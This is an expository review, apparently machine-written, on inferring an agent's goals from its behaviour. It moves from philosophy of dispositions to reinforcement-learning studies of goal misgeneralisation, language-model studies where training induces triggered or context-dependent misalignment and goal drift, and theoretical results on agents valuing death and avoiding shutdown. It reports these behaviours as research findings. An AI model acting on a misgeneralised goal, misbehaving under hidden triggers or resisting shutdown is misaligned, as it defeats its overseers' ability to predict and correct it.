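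Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, explains that it is hard to find anything in between because the clause has to exclude exactly the finks and masks, and it seems impossible to identify those cases without mentioning the disposition. Similarly, we count the salmon as interference and the mouse's dodging as part of the chase only because we already take the cat to be after a mouse.

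The philosopher Sungho Choi tries to avoid this circle by counting only ordinary conditions, as judged by the people who use the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most people use the concept of fragility, while only a few physicists use the concept of superconductivity. Choi accepts that if packing were common enough to count as an ordinary condition, wrapped glasses would not be fragile. But anyone about to unwrap one would still want to know how easily it breaks.

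### A suitable proportion

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, consider many cases instead of looking for one privileged test. On their proposal, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. Each case is very specific, such as a drop from exactly one metre onto a surface of a stated hardness. A few cases with sorcerers or packing make little difference to the proportion. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses their example of a sturdy concrete block that would shatter only if it landed on one corner with exactly the right angle and force. The block isn't fragile, because it would break in very few cases. But the proportion doesn't have to be high. Someone who would become violent on a third of evenings is disposed to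 become violent in the evening.

This allows for degrees, since one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more cases. It also suits goals quite well, since the cat can be after a mouse even though it would abandon the chase in the few cases where salmon appeared. But the cat would also go for cream in nearly every case with cream, so we still need a reason to treat the cases with mice as the relevant ones.

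Counting the cases is difficult too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their weights are supposed to depend partly on how close they are to actuality and on the speaker's context. There are also infinitely many cases, so comparing two proportions requires a rule for measuring infinite sets.

Vetter's main objection is that the definition doesn't say what a "suitable" proportion is suitable for. She estimates that a typical fragile object breaks in at least 70 per cent of the cases where someone drops it. If we count every situation it could be in, including those where it sits safely in a cupboard, the figure may be below 1 per cent. Both figures have to be suitable, because the object is fragile either way. But if any proportion between none and all can be suitable, the definition is barely informative. Defining a suitable proportion as one that makes the claim of fragility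 true doesn't help either.

Vetter also points out a problem with chance. Suppose a plate has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. It wouldn't definitely break in any kind of fall, so strictly it would break in none of the cases. She solves this by making each case specific enough to include the outcome, so that the plate breaks in 99 per cent of them. The same change is needed for a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

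Vetter herself prefers to count situations of every kind and require only a low proportion of them. In later work, she adds that the external circumstances should vary as much as possible, so that a glass's actual surroundings don't affect how fragile it is. This is the opposite of Choi's answer, and it makes a wrapped glass just as fragile as an unwrapped one. Her approach resembles the view that all possible situations count, and for the same reasons it needs some way of weighting them.

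Manley and Wasserman reply that context provides the standard. *Multi-track dispositions* (Vetter 2013) describes how this would work. The cases would rank objects from less to more fragile, and the context would set a threshold on that scale. Something could therefore count as fragile in aeronautics but not in everyday life.

The context can also change which of two objects is more fragile. Suppose a teacup breaks in 20 per cent of knocks and 50 per cent of sudden changes of temperature, while a laboratory beaker breaks in 60 per cent of knocks and never from a change of temperature. If both kinds of case count equally, the teacup is more fragile, at 35 per cent against 30. For a removal firm that expects nine knocks for every change of temperature, the beaker is much more fragile, at 54 per cent against 23. So the context has to provide the weight for each kind of case as well as the threshold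 for calling something fragile, and neither will be clear unless someone says what they want to know.

### Weighting situations by how the agent will be used

A decision can determine which starting situations count and how much weight each one gets. Suppose the owner of the corridor robot is deciding whether to run it. She earns £20 each time it reaches the charger and loses £5,000 each time it falls into the pit. The robot falls in whenever it starts in cell 2 and reaches the charger from everywhere else. If one start in 500 will be in cell 2, she gains about £10 per run on average. If one in 200 will be, she loses about £5 per run, even though the robot still reaches the charger 99.5 per cent of the time.

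In general, if a success earns G and a failure costs L, switching the robot on is worthwhile when the proportion of successes is above

L / (L + G).

Here the proportion is 99.6 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if a fall cost £20, and one third if it cost £10. This gives one answer to Vetter's question, since the proportion is suitable for a particular decision. It also explains why suitable proportions vary so widely. It isn't a theory of what "fragile" means, because people use the word without doing any such calculation.

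When bad behavior would do more harm in some situations than in others, a single proportion is not enough. The owner has to estimate how often each situation will arise, how likely the agent is to behave badly in it, and how much harm that would do. She multiplies the three numbers for each situation and adds up the results. A rare situation can matter more than all the common ones together if the harm in it would be large enough.

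The idea that situations should match the world someone wants to know about is much older than these calculations. The psychologist Egon Brunswik noticed that experimenters studied a representative sample of people but put them all in a few artificial situations. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, review his alternative, representative design, in which the experimenter draws situations at random from the environment or builds ones that preserve its properties.

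*Which world should be represented in representative design?* (Hoffrage and Hertwig, 2006) describes how Brunswik sampled situations in a study published in 1944. A psychology student was interrupted at various moments of her day, on the street, on campus and in the laboratory, and asked what she was looking at. In a passage the paper quotes, Brunswik granted that the sample might not be perfectly representative of "life", but he thought it more varied than any laboratory design could be.

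Robin Hogarth applies this to economics. He argues that tests in abstract settings support conclusions only about "abstract realities", which may have nothing to do with the realities people face. He asks researchers to use situations that represent whatever population they want to generalise to. That population need not be the agent's past. A record of the student's ordinary day is a good basis for predicting her next ordinary day, but a poor one for predicting how she will act when she joins a submarine crew.

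Sampling situations at their natural rates is also inefficient for finding rare failures. If one start in 200 is in cell 2 and the owner tests 100 starts at the same rates, she has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing the robot start there. She would do better to put it in cell 2 on purpose and multiply the result by 1/200. An observer can choose probes freely, as the third view recommends, and still weight the results by how often each situation will arise in use. The weighting also stops an observer from changing the verdict by repeating a favourable test.

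Rajcic and Søgaard apply a similar standard to studies in which language models form goals that depart from their instructions. They argue that the value of such a result depends on how likely the behaviour is in real use and whether it would plausibly cause harm. They also acknowledge that the ways people use these systems keep changing. Weights that are right this year may therefore be wrong next year. Still, the owner can correct them by counting how often the robot really starts in cell 2, which would not help correct simplicity weights.

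A more serious worry is that these weights could make goals unnecessary. An owner who knows how often each situation will arise, and what the robot does in it, can calculate her losses without asking what it is trying to do. A goal is most useful for predicting behaviour in situations nobody has tested or even listed, but the frequency of those situations is the hardest to estimate. In practice, people often know roughly what kinds of situation to expect but have tested only a few of each kind. They can then use the goal to predict behaviour in the rest, and the weights to see where a mistake about the goal would do the most damage.

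### Blame and future risk

Different questions about the same agent can call for different weights. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two boxes look almost identical. Anyone judging whether he is to blame needs to know what he was trying to do that night, and so should consider small variations on that night. If he would have taken the right box with clearer labels, and would have stopped if a colleague had warned him, then he was trying to help the patient.

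The hospital must also decide whether he can safely return to work, and it should base that decision on the shifts he is likely to have next year. If it has since moved the two boxes apart, the situation the inquiry focused on now has almost no weight in that decision.

Suppose the nurse would sell morphine to anyone who offered him enough money, but nobody ever has. His willingness to sell it has no bearing on whether he meant to harm the patient, but it matters a great deal if his next job is to run the hospital's drug supply.

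Both verdicts can be correct, since they answer different questions. It is a mistake to use the verdict on one question to answer the other, for instance by arguing that the nurse must be safe in the drug store because the inquiry cleared him. People with an interest in the outcome may do this deliberately, so anyone who gives a verdict should also state the question it answers and the weights used.

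### Whether there is a fact about the goal

If the weights depend on the question, the agent may have no goal apart from the questions people ask about it. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They hold that several interpretations of one system can be equally valid, as long as each predicts well in its own context.

Rajcic and Søgaard ask which cheese the mouse wants, and similar questions arise for any goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time or by a certain margin, and there is no general method for telling which. They propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents and studying features such as persistence, without first deciding what any agent's goal is.

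Rajcic and Søgaard's denial of an objective measure goes further than their argument supports. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once someone has chosen the frame, a train's speed is a fact. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the candidate goals and the weights, whether one goal predicts the behaviour better than another is a fact. Rajcic and Søgaard also need to explain why observers with different purposes so often agree. Almost anyone who watches a falcon hunt will conclude that it is after prey, and will predict its next move better as a result. The simplest explanation is that something about the falcon makes this goal fit its behaviour under nearly any reasonable weighting.

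The realist view that Tugby explores starts from that thought. It treats the cat's goal as a power directed at an effect, whether or not the effect ever occurs. It treats what the cat would do in other situations as a symptom of the goal, as a rash is a symptom of measles. Finks, masks and mimics don't threaten this view, since a symptom can be missing or misleading. A situation deserves more weight if behaviour there is more reliable evidence of the goal. The realist can agree that the inquiry and the hospital should examine different situations, but will insist that what the nurse was trying to do that night doesn't depend on who is asking.

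The realist has to explain how a property of the cat could be directed at mice rather than at small animals or food. Philosophers disagree about how powers are directed at anything. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, some treat it as a relation between properties, and others take it to be basic. It is also unclear how complex a power must be to count as a goal. If very simple powers count, salt has the goal of dissolving. Tugby mentions that impossible goals are a further problem. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which can't be done. They had a goal, but it is hard to see how they could have had a power to reach it.

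Looking inside an agent would help with finks and masks, even if it doesn't settle the dispute. An engineer can tell that a wrapped glass is fragile by examining its structure, without unwrapping it. Examining an agent in the same way could reveal what it would do in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. It could also help to separate goals from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent's whole policy isn't enough to do this, but two agents with the same policy may arrive at it by different calculations, which looking inside could reveal.

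Rajcic and Søgaard give several reasons for caution. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a sign that works for one may not work for another. Part of the goal may also lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse could learn to search for cheese while representing only something yellow. They also cite research in which brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task, whatever the animal's particular goal. There may therefore be no separate representation of the goal to find.

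Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded. But someone could presumably have told many of the networks apart by running them on examples from both tasks. The weights determine how a network responds to those examples, so the classifiers' failure to identify the task from the weights shows that the method was too weak. The networks also only sorted data into two classes, which is very different from pursuing a goal.

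To learn which internal patterns go with which goals, an observer needs examples of agents whose goals are already known. Someone has to label those examples, based on either the agents' behaviour or the way they were trained, and has to decide whether a mouse that goes for cheese in the maze and cream in the kitchen counts as "after cheese". The labels therefore depend on which situations the labeller counts. The observer also can't learn from the robot's circuits how often its owner will start it in cell 2.

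## How far behaviour in familiar situations settles behaviour in new ones

If an agent's behaviour in the situations it has met determined its behaviour everywhere else, an observer could predict the rest from a long enough record, and it would hardly matter which situations the observer counted. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from such a record, under assumptions that favour the observer.

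They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent always makes the decision it expects to yield the most utility. They also assume that the agent has correctly learned what each of its decisions leads to in the environment where the observer watches it, which they call grounding. The observer knows these effects too, because the agent has tried every decision often enough to reveal them. But the observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about which things in the environment cause which.

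The environment then changes through an intervention, which sets some condition from outside and overrides whatever normally produces it. An example is giving every patient a drug that brings their blood pressure to a certain level, rather than selecting patients who already have that blood pressure and may also be younger or fitter than the rest.

### A medical system and a second drug

In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. About 40 per cent of patients already have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients recover on B, and half recover on A. Among all patients, 60 per cent recover on B and 40 per cent on A. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The system has information about the drug, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover.

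Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent of patients respond to either treatment at this blood pressure, so we can't be sure the system will choose B, even though B seems the obvious choice. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the observations equally well. In one, 80 per cent of patients on the second drug would recover with B and 20 per cent with A. In the other, 40 per cent would recover with B and 80 per cent with A, so a system with this model would choose A.

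The results are known for 40 per cent of the patients and could be anything for the other 60 per cent. At worst, B helps none of the unknown group, and its average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. At best, A helps all of them, and its average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. The advantage of B over A in the system's world model could therefore be as low as −0.4. By the same reasoning, the advantage of A over B could be as low as −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one's minimum advantage is above zero, so the observer cannot rule out either. The record still narrows the possibilities a little, because without it both minimums would be −1.

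### How common the new condition has to be

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the proportion of cases in which the new condition already held, and suppose it was the same under both decisions. Let a and b be the average utilities of the two decisions in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest possible advantage of the better decision is

pa − (pb + 1 − p) = p(a − b) − (1 − p),

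which is above zero only if

a − b > (1 − p) / p.

This is a special case of Bellot and colleagues' main theorem, which also covers agents that learn something about each case, such as the patient's age, before deciding.

| How often the condition already held (p) | Gap needed to rule out the worse decision |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | more than 0.05 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.11 |
| 0.75 | more than 0.33 |
| 0.6 | more than 0.67 |
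| 0.5 or less | impossible |

At p = 0.5 the gap would have to exceed 1, which is the whole length of the scale. In the medical example p is 0.4, so the gap would have to exceed 1.5, but it is only 0.5. A record can therefore settle what the agent will do under an intervention only if the intervention takes something that was already true most of the time and makes it always true.

The rule is strict partly because it allows for every world model that fits the record, however contrived. An observer who finds some models more plausible than others could still say that the system will probably choose B. Bellot and colleagues call the non-probabilistic nature of their results a possible limitation. But a probabilistic answer would depend on the observer's prior, which would bring back the difficulties of weighting by simplicity.

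### Assumptions that help and assumptions that hurt

Experience of several environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose a change will give every patient a certain diet and a certain blood pressure, and 40 per cent of patients at the first hospital already had both. If the system has also worked at a second hospital, where everyone is put on that diet and 90 per cent have that blood pressure, the relevant p rises from 0.4 to 0.9. A gap of 0.11 at the second hospital would then be almost enough.

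The bounds also tighten if both the observer and the system know that, for example, hidden differences among patients of the same age are unrelated to blood pressure. The observer can then use results for patients with a particular blood pressure to learn something about patients without it.

Less favourable assumptions loosen the bounds. The table gives the results for the medical example.

| What the observer can assume | Smallest advantage of B over A | Smallest advantage of A over B |
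|---|---|---|
| The system is exactly right about the observed effects | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Its own idea of success covers at least 90 per cent of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, but 90 per cent of the new patients will have the level in question | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, and nothing else is known | −1 | −1 |

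In the last row, the agent knows that something will change but the observer can't say how, so no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. An agent that ignores small differences in utility is also harder to predict. If it reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by more than λ, the gap has to exceed (1 − p + λ) / p. For p = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the required gap doubles to 0.22.

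*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that the main results take the agent's utility function as given and fixed, although an agent may have acquired a goal that matches the intended one only in training. The third row of the table covers a mild version of this. But an observer trying to find out what an agent wants usually can't assume any connection between the agent's goal and the measured one, and without that assumption the bounds fall to −1 again.

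### Agents whose training left the goal open

The best-known experiments on this problem, from 2021 and 2022, used small agents in simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, and they became good at it. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

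Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward barely changed, so it had probably been getting coins only when it happened to run into them. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example.

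"Move right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit this behaviour, even with the coin moved. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "move right". But the agent's critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

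It is hard to say in advance how much variety in training is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. Agents needed more variety in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner. They kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

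Good performance on ordinary levels doesn't show which goal an agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested several training methods on two games about a mouse and cheese. With every method and every mix of training levels, agents did well on levels where the intended goal and its rival called for the same behaviour. The agents that did badly on levels where the two goals called for different behaviour were still competently pursuing the rival goal.

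Shah and colleagues define an agent's goal in a setting as a task it performs well there. On this definition, the CoinRun agent had two goals in training, to get the coin and to reach the end, and only the second when the coin was moved. The definition is consistent, but finding that an agent has a goal in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will have that goal in another. Someone who attributes goals to predict behaviour needs a definition under which the agent's goal all along was to reach the end.

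### When the agent changes what it meets

In CoinRun the experimenters moved the coin, but Shah and colleagues also built a world in which the agent causes the change itself. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees and gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops. It learns continuously, and nobody resets the grid. New trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 22 per cent with five trees, 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to leave most of the trees alone.

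At first the agent moved almost at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid usually held ten trees. Under these conditions, chopping faster always brought more reward. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both fitted its training, because it was too clumsy for the difference to matter. As it improved, trees became scarce, but it kept chopping. Most of the 256 copies of the grid it was learning in lost all their trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer, and after that the grids usually held six to nine.

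Weighting situations by how often the agent has met them is awkward here, because the weights change as the agent learns. A record that ended just before the collapse would have been long and consistent but contained very few situations with scarce trees.

Shah and colleagues tracked the change with probes. They placed a chosen number of trees at random, made every chopped tree grow back at once, and let the agent run for 200 steps. They scored its harvest on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches a policy that always goes for trees. Around the time of the collapse, the agent was still going for trees in probes with only one to three trees. Shah and colleagues note that the probes didn't reproduce the agent's own surroundings. An agent tends to chop nearby trees first, so the last few trees in its own grid would be further away than trees placed at random.

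The length of a run can have a similar effect. In another of their games, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. When placed in runs of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields they no longer needed. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced the grid without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

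### Predicting the goal from the training

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about these games, conjectures that when several goals fit the training, an agent usually learns the simplest one. "Go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and a network should need fewer of its parameters to encode it. A reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more.

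Later evidence supports the reader's suggestion. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running all 276 pairs of 24 objects 100 times each and recording which object the agent reached first.

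Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. In 89.7 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore meet the same situations in a different order and end up with different preferences, which an observer who only counts how often each situation occurred would miss.

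Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Both results come from image-reading networks in simple mazes, so a rule of thumb from one experiment may fail in a very similar-looking one.

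Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks. It represents the agent by a few numbers, which change during simulated training in whatever direction would earn more reward. It predicted the preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. This is the best support here for using history, though the model uses more information than a tally of situations would provide. Brown and Young also had to fit the model to what trained agents did in unfamiliar mazes, so its predictions relied on tests of similar agents.

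### Language models

The closest parallel to CoinRun among language models is *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026). The researchers gave Qwen and Llama models further training on examples in which every answer was appropriate in its own context, so checking the examples would have revealed nothing wrong. They then tested the models in a different context, where the same behaviour was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the proportion of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 per cent. On privacy it rose from at most 2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent. The effect was weaker for physical safety in the Llama models, which already did badly there and got worse by at most 6.3 percentage points.

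Bad behaviour can also be confined to situations that resemble the training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to cooking, but it sometimes gave them when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea. It never gave a misaligned answer to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when the remark was about a fishing trip.

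Dubiński and colleagues found a larger effect when the training data mixed insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1 per cent. With only 20 per cent insecure code, an instruction to format the answer as code raised the rates to 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Training a model on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove the problem. The researchers knew what to put in their questions because they knew what was in the training data. An observer with only the standard questions would have judged these models almost the same as well-behaved ones.

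How a task starts can affect a model's behaviour even when the model and its instructions stay the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far language models strayed from their assigned goal while trading stocks in a simulation. Models that normally kept to the goal often abandoned it when they took over from a weaker model that had already begun to stray. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. *Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which agents worked on a different goal for a time before returning to the original one. The longer they spent on the different goal, the further the goal they stated at the end was from their assigned one.

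Other effects of training spread less widely. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about AI systems that behave badly. The model behaved worse in tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning and didn't carry over to more realistic tests. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also cheated somewhat on other kinds of task, but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. An observer therefore can't assume that either a fault or good behaviour seen in one situation will appear in all others.

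Most of these studies measure how often a model gives bad answers, which is weaker evidence about goals than an agent running past a coin. A model that misbehaves in 8.7 per cent of its answers about fishing trips may have no goal that explains the misbehaviour. The results still show that behaviour in one set of situations is a poor guide to behaviour in another, so a goal inferred from the first set would be a poor guide too.

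### Using the history to choose the probes

These findings weaken one argument for counting only situations the agent has met, and strengthen the other. The argument from evidence was that a record is safer than a guess about what the agent would do elsewhere. The record is safer, but it often can't replace the guess, because (1 − p) / p grows so quickly as the new condition becomes rarer. The argument from origins is stronger because the order of Brown and Young's training tasks and the contents of Dubiński and colleagues' training data both helped to predict behaviour that no record of ordinary use would have revealed.

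The same formula directly supports using probes. If an observer creates the new condition in every case and lets the agent learn its effects, p becomes 1 and a gap of any size is enough. Often the observer can just watch what the agent does, as with the wall that CoinRun's agent could walk through.

However, probes only show how an agent responds to the conditions they vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for its user's meetings with friends, and kept doing so during it, when she wanted video calls. Few people testing the assistant in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic. Shah and colleagues list other conditions that stay fixed in training data without anyone choosing them, such as the absence of a major world war. The standard questions that Dubiński and colleagues' models passed were also probes, and they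 failed to reveal the models' other behaviour because they didn't mention fish or code.

Knowing how an agent was trained helps an observer decide what to vary. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so its position would have been on a list of features that never changed. Such a list is always incomplete and can't show which features matter, but an observer can test them one at a time. Someone who has only watched the trained agent play doesn't know whether the coin was always at the end in training or just in the levels they saw.

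## Whether situations the agent cannot leave should count

Once the corridor robot has fallen into the pit, it stays there whichever way it turns its wheels, so any goal about where it ends up rates the two movements equally. The same is true in every absorbing state, so starting an agent in one can't help to tell such goals apart. An observer may still need to consider these states, because what the agent stands to gain or lose by entering one can affect everything it does beforehand.

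### Weight that tells no goals apart

A rule that weights all states can easily put much of its weight on absorbing ones. If all six cells of the corridor have equal weight, the pit and the charger get a third of the total. The robot stays put in those two cells, as predicted under every goal, so the scores for "reach the charger" and "reach the nearest exit" both rise from 3/4 to 5/6. In general, if a fraction m of the weight is on absorbing states, the gap between any two goals' scores is 1 − m times what it would be with those states excluded.

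The fraction of the weight on absorbing states, which the agent cannot leave, can be close to 1. If a recording continues for 1,000 steps after the robot sets off from cell 4, the robot spends all but the first two steps at the charger. An observer who counts physical arrangements of the robot's parts will find far more wrecks than working robots. Suppose 98 per cent of the weight is on absorbing states and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every policy then scores within 0.02 of the best one, so if Xu and Rivera's tolerance is set at 0.02, every policy is near-optimal for every goal.

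MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids most of this dilution, because a situation with only one option adds log 1 − log 1 = 0 to the score. But the observer has to sum the scores, because averaging them over the steps would bring the dilution back.

### What death is worth

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and 0 for each step after it dies. It can live for up to ten steps or end its life sooner. The table shows how its total reward changes when someone subtracts 2 from the reward for every living step, and when they also subtract 2 from the reward for every step after death.

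| Steps lived | Original rewards | 2 less while alive | 2 less throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the agent does best to live as long as it can. If 2 is subtracted from the reward at each step while it is alive, it does best to die at once. If 2 is also subtracted at each step after death, a long life is best again. If every life lasted exactly ten steps, subtracting 2 only while the agent is alive would lower every total by 20 and wouldn't change which behavior is best.

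Adding a constant c to an agent's reward for each step it is alive adds c × T to the value of a life of T steps. This can't affect a choice between lives of the same length, but it can reverse a choice between a longer life and a shorter one. For example, an agent that must work for ten steps will choose a job with a reward of 3 per step over one with a reward of 1. If both rewards were 4 lower, it would still prefer the first job, but it would rather die, which has a reward of 0, than do either. An observer who has only seen the agent choose between jobs can tell which job it prefers, but not whether it would rather die than work.

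This affects some methods for inferring goals. Amin and Singh don't distinguish goals whose rewards differ only by an added constant, and Cao and colleagues recover a reward only up to such a constant. Both are right as long as the constant is also added in absorbing states. A problem arises when someone uses the recovered reward but assumes that a finished run is worth 0.

This problem arises in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that common versions implicitly give a reward of 0 to absorbing states, which the agent cannot leave. One popular reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it encourages the agent to stay alive. Another, log D, is never positive, so it can't teach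 the agent to value survival. The choice of formula therefore biases the agent for or against survival in a way that may not match the expert's preference.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that an agent given positive rewards may loop instead of finishing its task. Suppose the expert finishes in ten steps, each expert-like move gives a reward of 1, other moves give 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. Copying the expert to the end gives a total discounted reward of about 9.6, while making one expert-like move, stepping back and repeating this forever gives about 50.

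The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the value of the final step T as

r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) × r(s_a),

where s_a is the absorbing state and the sum runs over all later steps t. This is a good solution when the expert's recorded runs include endings. A record without any would leave nothing to learn this reward from.

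### Death in universal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found the same reversal in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs that simulate these environments stop producing output. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, since an agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions. On this interpretation, if the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3 per cent chance of dying at that step.

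Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0, even though nobody has specified a value for death. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a version of the agent that knows its true environment will never take an action that means certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers.

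AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can learn only from surviving. Suppose an agent starts out thinking its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of only 11 per cent, and after 50 steps about 0.5 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it is taking tends to zero, whatever the true risk. But AIXI may go on believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has always kept away from the cliff.

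An agent's behaviour near danger is hard to interpret. An agent that passes close to a hazard may not mind dying, or it may have survived so often that it thinks the hazard is harmless. A longer record of survival makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the first.

### Shutdown that training never included

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what an agent will do when it first has the option to shut down. They consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and call these the training-compatible goals. The agent then enters a new situation where only one action leads to a shutdown state. None of the states it can now reach, including the shutdown state, appeared in training.

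The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state, one the agent can keep returning to. The swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training, so both versions of the goal fit the training record equally well, even though they can lead to opposite choices.

For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can either shut down or stay in a room forever. It gets the shutdown reward only once, while staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the room's reward. If the reward is 5 for shutdown and 0.2 for the room, the agent shuts down, because 5 is more than 2. Swapping the two rewards makes it stay, because 50 is more than 0.2. But a swap doesn't always change the agent's choice from staying to shutting down. If the reward is 1 for shutdown and 2 for the room, the agent stays both before and after the swap.

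Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours avoiding it, but some goals that favour avoiding shutdown have no partner that favours it. With n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent when there are nine states.

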